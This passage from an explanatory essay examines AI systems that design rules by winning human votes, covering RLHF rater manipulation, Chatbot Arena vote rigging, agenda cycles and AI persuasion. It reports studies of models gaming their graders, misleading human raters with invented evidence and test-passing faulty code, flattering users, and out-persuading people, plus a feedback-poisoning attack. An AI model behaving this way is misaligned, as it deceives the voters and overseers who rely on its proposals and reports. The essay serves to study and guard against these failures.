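Players can also steer the training through their contributions, which the virtual players learn from. For example, the earlier mechanism pays the head player 11 coins for contributing all 10 when the tail players have 2 each. An honest head player who wants money accepts, gaining 1 coin per round. Head players could instead refuse to contribute throughout a ten-round game, giving up 10 coins each. If the virtual players learn from this that head players contribute only when they get 13 coins back, training would favor a mechanism that pays 13. Under that mechanism, each head player would earn 2 coins more per round in the next game than under the old offer, or 20 more in total.

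The tail players would still vote for this mechanism, because it gives each of them 4.2 coins and they get only 3.2 when the head player contributes nothing. They would get 4.9 if the head player accepted 11. Earlier, the threat to stop contributing secured the head player only the 10 coins they could have kept anyway. By bluffing during training, the head player can also secure part of the other 6.

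Votes count equally, but wealthier players can exert more of this kind of pressure. By contributing nothing, the head player can remove 16 of the fund's 25.6 coins, while a tail player can remove only 3.2.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will be used in training may try to sway the final mechanism, and that nothing guarantees the process is robust to this. They add that the problem has no direct parallel in language models, which seems wrong, since chatbot companies also train on choices made by people who will use the result. Balaguer and colleagues likewise list strategic voting as a limitation of HCMD-zero.

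These are predictions. No experiment with a vote-trained mechanism has observed players voting falsely or holding back coins to influence later training, and neither DeepMind study was designed to detect it. The closest evidence comes from simulations described by Tacchetti and colleagues, in which bidders in repeated auctions learned to collude on low bids. They colluded more often when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the second-highest bid. A direct test would let the same people play over several training cycles, tell only half of them that their choices shape the next mechanism, and compare how the two groups vote and contribute.

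### Training methods that reward honesty

The theory is more developed for RLHF, where a rater may want to influence a chatbot that many others will use. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies *k* raters who each judge *n* pairs of options. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by answering as if they had different preferences.

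In one of their examples, two raters each care about a single feature, say detail for the first and simplicity for the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on simplicity. If both raters are honest, A has the higher total benefit, 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike simplicity as much as they like detail, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the AI chooses B. The first rater's actual benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

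One strategic rater can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under one existing method, a rater who exaggerates about a feature nobody cares about can reduce the average benefit from almost the maximum to almost zero.

Completely preventing manipulation by raters limits the benefit that training can guarantee. Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest attainable average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. With four raters the limit is a quarter, and collecting more comparisons does not raise it. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater, which can leave everyone else with nothing, or always choose between the same two options, which may be worthless to everybody.

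Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by restricting the problem. It first estimates the weight each rater gives to every feature, separately for each rater, by finding the weights that make that rater's answers most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE). It then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each possible RL policy using the median weights that are worst for that policy among those consistent with the data, and picks the policy with the highest score.

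The median discourages exaggeration. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the average is 4. If the last rater reports 1,000 instead of 10, the average jumps to 202, but the median is still 3. This rater can move the median only by reporting less than 3, which moves it further away from 10.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is

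$$\text{gain} \le \text{const}\cdot\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

and, if everyone is honest, the average benefit falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\text{loss} \le \text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + \text{const}\cdot k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the number of features. The number *κ* is large when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the AI could adopt, and *κ*\* measures the same thing for the best policy alone. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater halves the possible gain from lying. But the last term also contains *k*, so if the number of raters doubles, each must make roughly four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

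These conditions rule out the investment game. HCMD-zero collected one vote per player, which is far too few to estimate 120 weights for each person. The method also assumes that the AI can set the average level of each feature independently. Payments from a shared fund violate this, because a coin paid to one player is not available to another. The first part of the loss shrinks only if the median weight is close to the average weight, which may not be true when a few people care intensely about something.

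Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF. They prove that it becomes strategyproof as raters' choices become perfectly consistent, provided that people compare the same mix of options that the trained model will face. The results differ because the models use the ratings differently. The model that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse in effect answers each question by picking a rater at random, much as in Koster's lottery, so exaggeration has no effect. The system in Kleine Buening's example always chooses the option with the highest total. Developers who push a chatbot hard towards high scores move it closer to that system, which can bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

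Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to build a random ballot into a single model, without training one for each person. In the worst case, a random ballot achieves almost none of the attainable benefit, because it doesn't account for how strongly a minority feels. The loss was limited on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Another approach is to train the AI to resist misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes learned auctions whose training includes a penalty based on the most that any bidder could gain by lying. The computer has to search for the most profitable lie, and a weak search underestimates the gain. An auction can therefore appear to resist lying during training but still reward a bidder who finds a better lie.

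### Rigged votes on chatbot leaderboards

The best evidence on how easily people could steer votes about AI comes from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores calculated from these votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that simple text classifiers could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, so an attacker could identify the model despite the anonymous voting. They then added simulated biased votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Lifting a model near the bottom by four places took 381 biased votes. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, but the attacker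 would have had to request about 206,000 comparisons, because most did not include that model.

Attackers can avoid much of that waste by also voting on pairs that do not include their model, as A's supporters did with B and C. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 rigged votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Rigging only the comparisons that involved the favoured model raised it by about 4 places on average, and rigging every comparison raised it by about 10. Even when the favoured model never appeared, it gained 5 or 6 places.

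Honest votes can also skew a ranking. Using a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, raised one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding only comparisons in Hungarian, a language it handled relatively well, so every added vote could be honest. A vote-trained mechanism would have the same weakness if participants could choose the situations they vote on. The researchers also raised some models by up to 15 places by adding copies of carefully chosen rival models, and raised one by 45 places by combining the two methods. The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so a larger leaderboard is only somewhat safer.

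All three teams used stored votes and did not alter the live rankings. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate theirs. Even without an attack, close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change the order at the top. There is evidence of strategic voting in political elections, however. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that both strategic voting and strategic nomination of candidates worked in Kiribati, which has used the Borda count. These tactics seem to have been much less effective in Nauru, whose version of the count gives lower-ranked candidates a smaller share of the points.

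Leaderboard votes only rank models, but feedback used in training can change them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that a single ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes could plant false information in a model later trained on that feedback, affecting its answers to all users.

Operators can make fake votes harder to cast by requiring logins, limiting the number of votes per account and screening out bots. They can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns, but Huang and colleagues found that attackers can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their own model isn't involved. Operators can expose these attackers by publishing a slightly altered ranking, though honest visitors then see less accurate results. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite, and the best attack strategies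 they tested still moved a model up 6 or 7 places.

That last defence would be dangerous for an AI that proposes rules for a group, because it would also discard the honest votes of a dissenting minority. Logins are safer, but they only stop people from voting more than once. Many residents could still vote against an offer they would be glad to have because they expect the AI to propose a better one.

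## How an AI can win votes without serving the voters

A group may not get what it wants even when everyone votes honestly, because the result also depends on which proposals reach the ballot and what voters know about them. An AI that writes the proposals can influence both.

### Winning four elections and changing nothing

Suppose three people have 12 coins to divide, and each votes for whichever of two divisions pays them more. An equal split of (4, 4, 4) loses to (6, 6, 0), because the first two voters gain. That division loses to (0, 7, 5), which loses to (3, 0, 9), which loses to (4, 4, 4). An AI that proposed these divisions in turn would win four elections in a row, each by two votes to one, and leave everyone with the same 4 coins they had at the start.

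Any division of the coins can be outvoted, because someone can propose taking the coins of one person who has some and sharing them between the other two, who will both vote for the change.

Someone who chooses what goes on the ballot and when voting stops can exploit the cycle. To enrich the first voter, they can end the voting at (11, 1, 0) instead of (4, 4, 4).

| Current division | Proposed division | Voters in favour |
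|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | (6, 6, 0) | First and second |
| (6, 6, 0) | (0, 7, 5) | Second and third |
| (0, 7, 5) | (3, 0, 9) | First and third |
| (3, 0, 9) | (11, 1, 0) | First and second |

The first voter ends up with 11 of the 12 coins after four honest majority votes. The second and third voters would both prefer the original equal split, but it isn't on the ballot again.

In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this power can be almost unlimited. In McKelvey's model, policies vary in at least two respects, such as the level of tax and the share spent on schools, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Usually, every policy then loses a majority vote to some other policy. In that case, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

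The person setting the agenda has to know what voters want, which a vote model predicts. The voters also have to judge each pair of options without looking ahead. If the third voter had foreseen the last proposal in the table, they would have voted against (3, 0, 9) and kept their 5 coins.

An AI rewarded only for votes has no favourite voter to enrich, but the people who run it might.

### Why the tournament found no cycles

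Koster and colleagues found no cycles in simulated elections between the rules in their family. The family has two dimensions, *w* and *v*, so McKelvey's result doesn't rule cycles out. A more likely explanation is that every rule in the family treats players alike. In the groups that voted in the human elections, the three tail players had the same endowment, so they received the same payment if they contributed the same amount. A rule that is good for one of them is then good for all three, who make up a majority. If majorities follow the tail players' shared ranking of the rules, they cannot form a cycle. None of the rules could take from one tail player to pay the other two, as (6, 6, 0) does.

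HCMD-zero's network also treats players alike, but this protects them less when each has a different endowment. With endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3 coins, for example, such a network could learn to tell the players apart and favour any three of them.

Without these limits, an AI that trains against copies of itself might cycle through the same proposals. The risk depends largely on how much it changes its proposal at each step. Suppose three players with endowments of 4 coins share 12 coins per round for ten rounds and vote according to HCRM's formula. A small move from (4, 4, 4) to (4.1, 4.1, 3.8) would win an expected 1.505 of the 3 votes, barely better than a tie, because the third player's loss almost cancels out the others' gains. A jump to (6, 6, 0) would win 2 votes. Small updates against a nearly identical copy, as in HCMD-zero's training, therefore provide little reward for entering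 the cycle. A language model that drafts an entirely new proposal each time can make the larger jumps.

Each of an AI's proposals might beat the one before even if the proposals were going in a cycle, and its developers could mistake this for progress. They would discover the cycle only by comparing new proposals with much older ones, as Balaguer and colleagues did when deciding whether to stop training HCMD-zero. Later versions of HCMD-zero won more and more votes against earlier ones, so there was no sign of a cycle.

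### Voting before the costs arrive

People who vote after a short trial can judge only what has happened so far. In the shared-pool game described earlier, a full pool holds 200 units, and whatever players return to it grows by 40 percent. Suppose players keep half the pool in every round under one rule, and two sevenths, the most the pool can sustain, under another. The table shows the total the four players would have kept under each rule.

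| Rounds played | Keeping half | Keeping two sevenths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 114 |
| 4 | 253 | 229 |
| 5 | 277 | 286 |
| 10 | 324 | 571 |
| 40 | 333 | 2,286 |

If people vote after four rounds for the rule that has paid them more so far, the first rule wins, even though it would earn them only about a seventh as much as the other over 40 rounds. An AI could end up favoring the first rule without planning to, because if its reward is a vote after round 4, later rounds can't affect its training.

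Players who can see the pool shrinking might vote for the second rule anyway. The risk is greater when voters can't yet see the harm, for example if a town pays out its road maintenance budget and the roads take ten years to fail. Human politicians have the same incentive. In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus described a "political business cycle", in which governments stimulate the economy before an election and leave the costs until afterwards.

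Early votes also work against rules that hurt voters before helping them. The AI mechanism in the shared-pool experiments cut some players off for up to five rounds before making them a generous offer. A player who had to vote during those rounds would have experienced the punishment but not the offer.

The investment game gave HCRM little room to exploit short trials. HCRM had to pay out the whole fund in every round, and players received new endowments each time, so it could not borrow from later rounds to please voters in earlier ones.

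### Approval without correctness

Even patient voters may be unable to tell whether a proposal is good. When raters in RLHF have the same problem with a model's answers, the model may learn to give answers that only look right to them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this using questions about long passages and programming problems. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 computing students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the models were barely more accurate. In one setup, where the reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The models had learned to invent or select evidence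 for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in this experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the passages at all. When the critics repeated the training for one of the three setups with full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. Even with the passages still cut short, the newer model did not show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, though it learned little.

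The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges, so the people in the original study may well have been misled. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is more relevant to votes on proposals whose consequences neither the AI nor the voters can check, because the reward may also go to whatever sounds right in those votes.

ICLR Blogposts accepts that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained that May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and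 other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

In effect, OpenAI held a vote and the worse model won. The ratings were only one cause of the model's flattery, and OpenAI did not say how much they contributed. Researchers also have difficulty working out how much ratings contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of the truth. An analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which the *Hofstadter-Mobius* paper summarises, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. But according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most evidence that RLHF strengthens the tendency is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from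 that of the training algorithm.

An AI that writes proposals in words could win votes by being vague. Supporters of both the libertarian and the liberal egalitarian rule might vote for "Everyone who does their part will get a fair share", because each group can read its own idea of fairness into it. HCRM could not do this because it had to pay each player a definite number of coins.

### Learning what the grader wants

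A model's grader is whatever scores its work, usually an automated process. In an election on the AI's proposals, the voters are the grader. A model may learn that a certain kind of answer tends to be rewarded without recognizing that it is being graded. More capable models can also work out what their grader rewards and aim for that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages models to try to please their grader. Such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the grader and the developers disagree. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented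 documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time after the first set of documents and 9 percent after the second. An earlier version broke it 40 percent of the time after the first set and 24 percent after the second. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have kept its promise more often after the first set. The model had come to pay more attention to the grader's wishes during training.

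The study tested unfinished versions, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so the results can't show how a released model would behave. They do show that a model's good behaviour during an evaluation may depend on what it believes the evaluator rewards. If an AI proposes fair rules only because it expects a vote on them, it may stop proposing them when the votes stop.

HCRM is too simple for this problem because its inputs contained no information about the election. It could exploit mistakes in the vote model, but only if training happened to favour payments that did so.

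### A rule that pays and a model that argues

HCRM also could not talk to players, so it could gain votes only through what it paid them, and they could check their payments on the screen. A language model can propose a rule and then argue for it. If people like the argument more than the rule, the model can win votes without improving the rule.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such arguments can be. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those after a chat about a non-political topic.

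The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

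In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI could therefore influence what people did with their money as well as what they said.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when the other side was making things up.

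Studies of elections have also found that AI models can persuade people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments before national elections, in which about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot.

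Shifts of this size could decide a close vote. HCRM won 54.5 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule. If an AI advocate for that rule had persuaded one in ten of HCRM's voters to switch, HCRM would have lost with 49.1 percent, even though neither rule's payouts had changed.

However, researchers paid people to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more natural situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point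 on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world.

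This is less reassuring for votes on an AI's own proposals. If a town asks residents to vote on a rule an AI wrote, many will want an explanation, and the AI may be the obvious one to ask. That conversation would be closer to the open one that moved opinion by 21 points than to the covert campaign. No experiment has tested an AI that argues for its own proposal to people who will live under it.

### Choosing the rivals and timing the vote

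Koster and colleagues want people to choose the rivals that an AI's proposal faces, as one way for humans to keep control. This prevents the AI from selecting weak rivals, but gives those people the power that McKelvey described. A rule set in advance can limit that power by requiring every new proposal to also face the original arrangement and all earlier winners. In the example with 12 coins, (11, 1, 0) would then lose to the equal split. The rule can't produce a winner where none exists, since the equal split loses to (6, 6, 0), but it would reveal the cycle.

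Designers can also limit what the AI may propose. Balaguer and colleagues write that this may be crucial in real-world uses, to avoid testing harmful rules on people. Requiring a rule to treat people in the same position alike would exclude (6, 6, 0) when all three people have equal claims. An and Du describe networks with this requirement built in. They warn that a system can break the requirement unnoticed when developers only penalise violations during training.

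Holding the vote later gives delayed harms time to appear and persuasion time to wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A month is probably too short a delay, because in the election studies that Vanguard describes, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

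But training an AI on late votes is slow. HCMD-zero needed seven cycles of human votes, which would take seven years with one vote a year. It would be more practical to train on early votes, adopt the winning rule for a limited period, and require a second vote to keep it. That vote should come after the rule's main downsides have had time to appear, which for a road budget might take many years.

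### Who explains the proposal, and who checks it

An AI that is rewarded for winning votes has a reason to oversell its proposals, so they should be explained to voters by a person or by a separate system whose reward doesn't depend on the result. Opponents of the proposal should also have an advocate of similar ability, or voters may choose the worse rule because its advocate is more persuasive. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages, though this only reduces its persuasiveness to that of a very good debater.

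Voters should also know what the advocate is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues on which earlier work had found opinions easy to influence. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card stating that the chatbot intended to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. For them, the estimated persuasive effect was at least 2 points lower on all 60 issues. A simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general warnings before a conversation and, in one study, added information about the chatbot's specific motives. Both measures take little effort, but they help only if the operator knows and admits that the system is trying to persuade.

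People depend less on an advocate when they can inspect a proposal themselves. HCRM has no memory, so anyone with access to it can enter one round's endowments and contributions and see how much each player would be paid. Balaguer and colleagues say they could not have analysed HCMD-zero the way they did if it had a memory. A short written formula is even easier to check and leaves less room for a misleading explanation.

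Inspection works best when the people doing it form their own view first. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for farmers with the help of AI agents. The analysts made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. When the agent contradicted their initial view, they changed their minds in 60 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. Even so, 52 percent of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's.

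The researchers made the agents' preferences unusually strong to measure their influence, so everyday effects may be smaller. But a town that asks experts to check an AI's proposal should have them record their own judgement before they consult another AI about it. The experts should also test the rule on cases they choose themselves, such as a head player who contributes nothing or a tail player who gives less than the other two. Even a complete list of payments won't show how people will change their behaviour in response, so the experts would still need evidence from people who have lived under the rule.

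## Other ways to combine votes, and what they cost

A town has 60 residents in its centre and 40 in outlying villages. An AI has drafted four new bus timetables, and the table shows how many minutes a day each would save people compared with the current one.

| Timetable | Each centre resident | Each village resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | −6 | 3.6 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
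| C | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

If everyone votes for the shorter journey, A beats every other timetable by 60 votes to 40, and an AI trained in elections between its own drafts would learn to propose A. If each draft ran only against the current timetable, B, C and D would each win all 100 votes and A only 60, so the AI would learn to propose one of those three instead. This protects the villages only until the town adopts B, because A would then beat the current timetable by 60 votes to 40.

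### Five objectives and four timetables

Designers can keep the votes and change what the AI does with them. In the formulas below, *s* is a group's share of the population, *u*(*x*) is the benefit that option *x* gives each of its members, and *P*(*x* ≻ *y*) is the share of people who prefer *x* to *y*. Majority rule picks the option, if there is one, with

$$P(x \succ y) > \tfrac{1}{2}\quad\text{for every other option } y$$

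Maximising the average benefit means choosing

$$\arg\max_x \sum_g s_g\,u_g(x)$$

This selects C, under which each centre resident loses 6 minutes compared with A and each villager gains 14. But averaging doesn't protect any particular group. If A saved centre residents 15 minutes instead of 10, its average would rise to 6.6 and it would win, even though villagers would still be 6 minutes worse off.

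The max-min objective, which people often associate with the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the group that does worst:

$$\arg\max_x \min_g u_g(x)$$

It selects timetable D. Chakraborty and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method groups raters by their choices, fits a separate reward model to each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group's score. They reported that win rates for minority groups improved by more than 33 percent without a loss for majority groups. However, the objective doesn't account for a group's size or what the other groups give up. It would rank D above a timetable that saved centre residents 100 minutes and villagers 4.

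A lottery over proposals sounds like a way to give the minority a share of the outcomes. The maximal lottery, which Nash learning from human feedback aims for, chooses probabilities *p* that no rival set of probabilities *q* can beat on average:

$$\arg\max_p \min_q \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\big[P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)\big]$$

As Halpern and colleagues explain, if one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the town would run timetable A every time. Drawing one ballot at random would produce A 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent, and villagers would lose 0.4 minutes on average.

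The maximal lottery differs from majority rule only when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example with 12 coins, it would give (6, 6, 0), (0, 7, 5) and (3, 0, 9) a one-third chance each. It would never select the equal split, which loses to two of those three. NLHF may have low distortion, but a permanent minority never wins under it.

The fifth objective keeps majority rule but first removes every option that leaves some group below a floor *b*:

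$$u_g(x) \ge b_g \quad\text{for every group } g$$

With a floor of zero, meaning that no group may end up worse off than now, A drops out and B wins.

| Objective | Choice | Centre | Villages | What the AI has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | +10 | −6 | Which option each person prefers |
| Average benefit | C | +4 | +8 | How much each person gains, on a common scale |
| Worst-off group | D | +5 | +5 | Who is in which group, and gains on a common scale |
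| Maximal lottery | A | +10 | −6 | The share of people who prefer each option in each pair |
| Majority with a floor | B | +8 | +1 | Preferences, and whether any group falls below its floor |

A vote-seeking AI has little reason to give a protected group more than the floor. In the example where 40 coins arrived from outside and the AI learned to pay a disabled player nothing, a floor of 7 coins would lead it to pay that player exactly 7 and the other three 11 each.

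Floors can also limit an AI that maximises average benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising the average subject to floors is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of benefits, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. They tested this on preferences estimated from 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Without floors, some people fared worse than they would have under a coin toss, whether the system maximised average benefit, used ordinary RLHF or followed a random ballot. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but the average benefit dropped. Most of the drop was due to a few people whose floors were hard to meet. The mathematics also implies that each further rise in the floors lowers the average by at least as much as the one before, so modest floors may lower it only slightly and high ones a great deal.

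### Measuring how a group fares

The scores that an AI learns from votes are harder to compare than minutes. Suppose villagers vote less predictably than centre residents, so that each minute saved adds only a third as much to their scores. Then A scores 10 for the centre and −2 for the villages, and its average of 5.2 is the highest of the four. Although nobody's journey has changed, an AI that maximised the average score would switch from C to A. One that maximised the lowest group score would switch from D to C, whose village score is 2.7 against D's 1.7.

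One vote per person also provides too little information for objectives that favour equality. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a single comparison from each person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions, because they show which preferences the same person holds. Asking people to pick the best of three options or recording how long they take to decide can also help. With one vote per player, the DeepMind researchers could have protected head players, because they had assigned that role themselves, but they could hardly have identified a minority they didn't already know about.

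Someone also has to decide which groups count. Grouping people by address separates centre residents from villagers, but if 5 of the 40 villagers live beside a stop that C drops, the villages' average hides their loss. Sorting people by how they vote instead finds the divisions that show up most strongly in the votes, which may not be the ones that matter most. The proportional rule of Kraiczy and colleagues doesn't require naming groups in advance, but it still leaves out groups below its threshold size.

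Protecting more groups leaves fewer votes from each. Splitting HCMD-zero's 1,656 players into 20 groups would put about 83 in each. If all 20 groups liked a mechanism equally well, chance alone would typically make the lowest-scoring group's support look about 10 percentage points lower than it was. Max-min training would then move money towards that group, even though it liked the mechanism as much as the others did.

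Floors have the same problem. Suppose a mechanism needs at least half the votes in every group, and its true support is 55 percent in each of 20 groups. Each group has about an 18 percent chance of falling below half in the sample, so there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one group does, and the test blocks a mechanism that most members of every group prefer.

The designers could block a mechanism only when the evidence against it is statistically significant. This would prevent most false alarms, but a sample of 83 people from a group with 45 percent support for the mechanism would trigger the block only about one time in five. With samples this small, designers have to risk either blocking good proposals or missing real objections, unless they recruit many more people from the groups that need protection.

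### Holding out for more

If the floor is a vote within each group, each group has a veto and can use it to bargain. Villagers gain 1 minute under B, but they gain 8 if they reject it and the AI then offers C. Centre residents can likewise reject C in the hope of getting B. While both groups hold out, the town keeps the current timetable, although everyone would be better off under either B or C. Max-min training gives groups a different incentive, which is to appear worse off than they are.

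An older objection to minority vetoes is that they entrench the status quo. Suppose the current timetable already favours the villages, and under a new one each centre resident would save 6 minutes and each villager would lose 1. The average gain is 3.2 minutes, but a floor of zero rules out the change. The veto protects whichever group benefits from the current arrangement, which may be the more privileged one.

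One answer is to measure the floor from something other than the status quo. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest alternatives such as what a person would get from a coin toss between the options, or a fixed limit on how much of their highest attainable benefit anyone can lose. These floors don't automatically favour existing arrangements, but somebody has to choose among them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets the floors, and point out that ordinary RLHF already distributes influence through the choice of raters.

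The most defensible floors are probably narrow ones that officials can check without asking the group, such as a rule that every village keeps a morning and an evening bus. Villagers can't raise such a floor by voting falsely, but it covers only harms that someone anticipated.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

Bridging rules favour proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The published algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

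$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is a general average, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, *f*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint and *f*<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant. The computer estimates all of these from the ratings, so nobody has to label a rater as left-wing or right-wing. The last term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint as far as possible. The fitting procedure penalises large values of *i* more than large values of *f*, so it attributes one-sided support to viewpoint where possible. In the basic version, X shows a note if *i*<sub>n</sub> reaches 0.40.

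Suppose 60 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 40 have a viewpoint of −1, with no penalties or differences in generosity. If all of the 60 and none of the 40 find a note helpful, the best fit gives *μ* + *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. If 55 percent of each camp find another note helpful, it gets 0.55 and no slant. The second note has fewer supporters (55 against 60) but a higher score, because the score averages the two camps' approval rates without weighting them by size.

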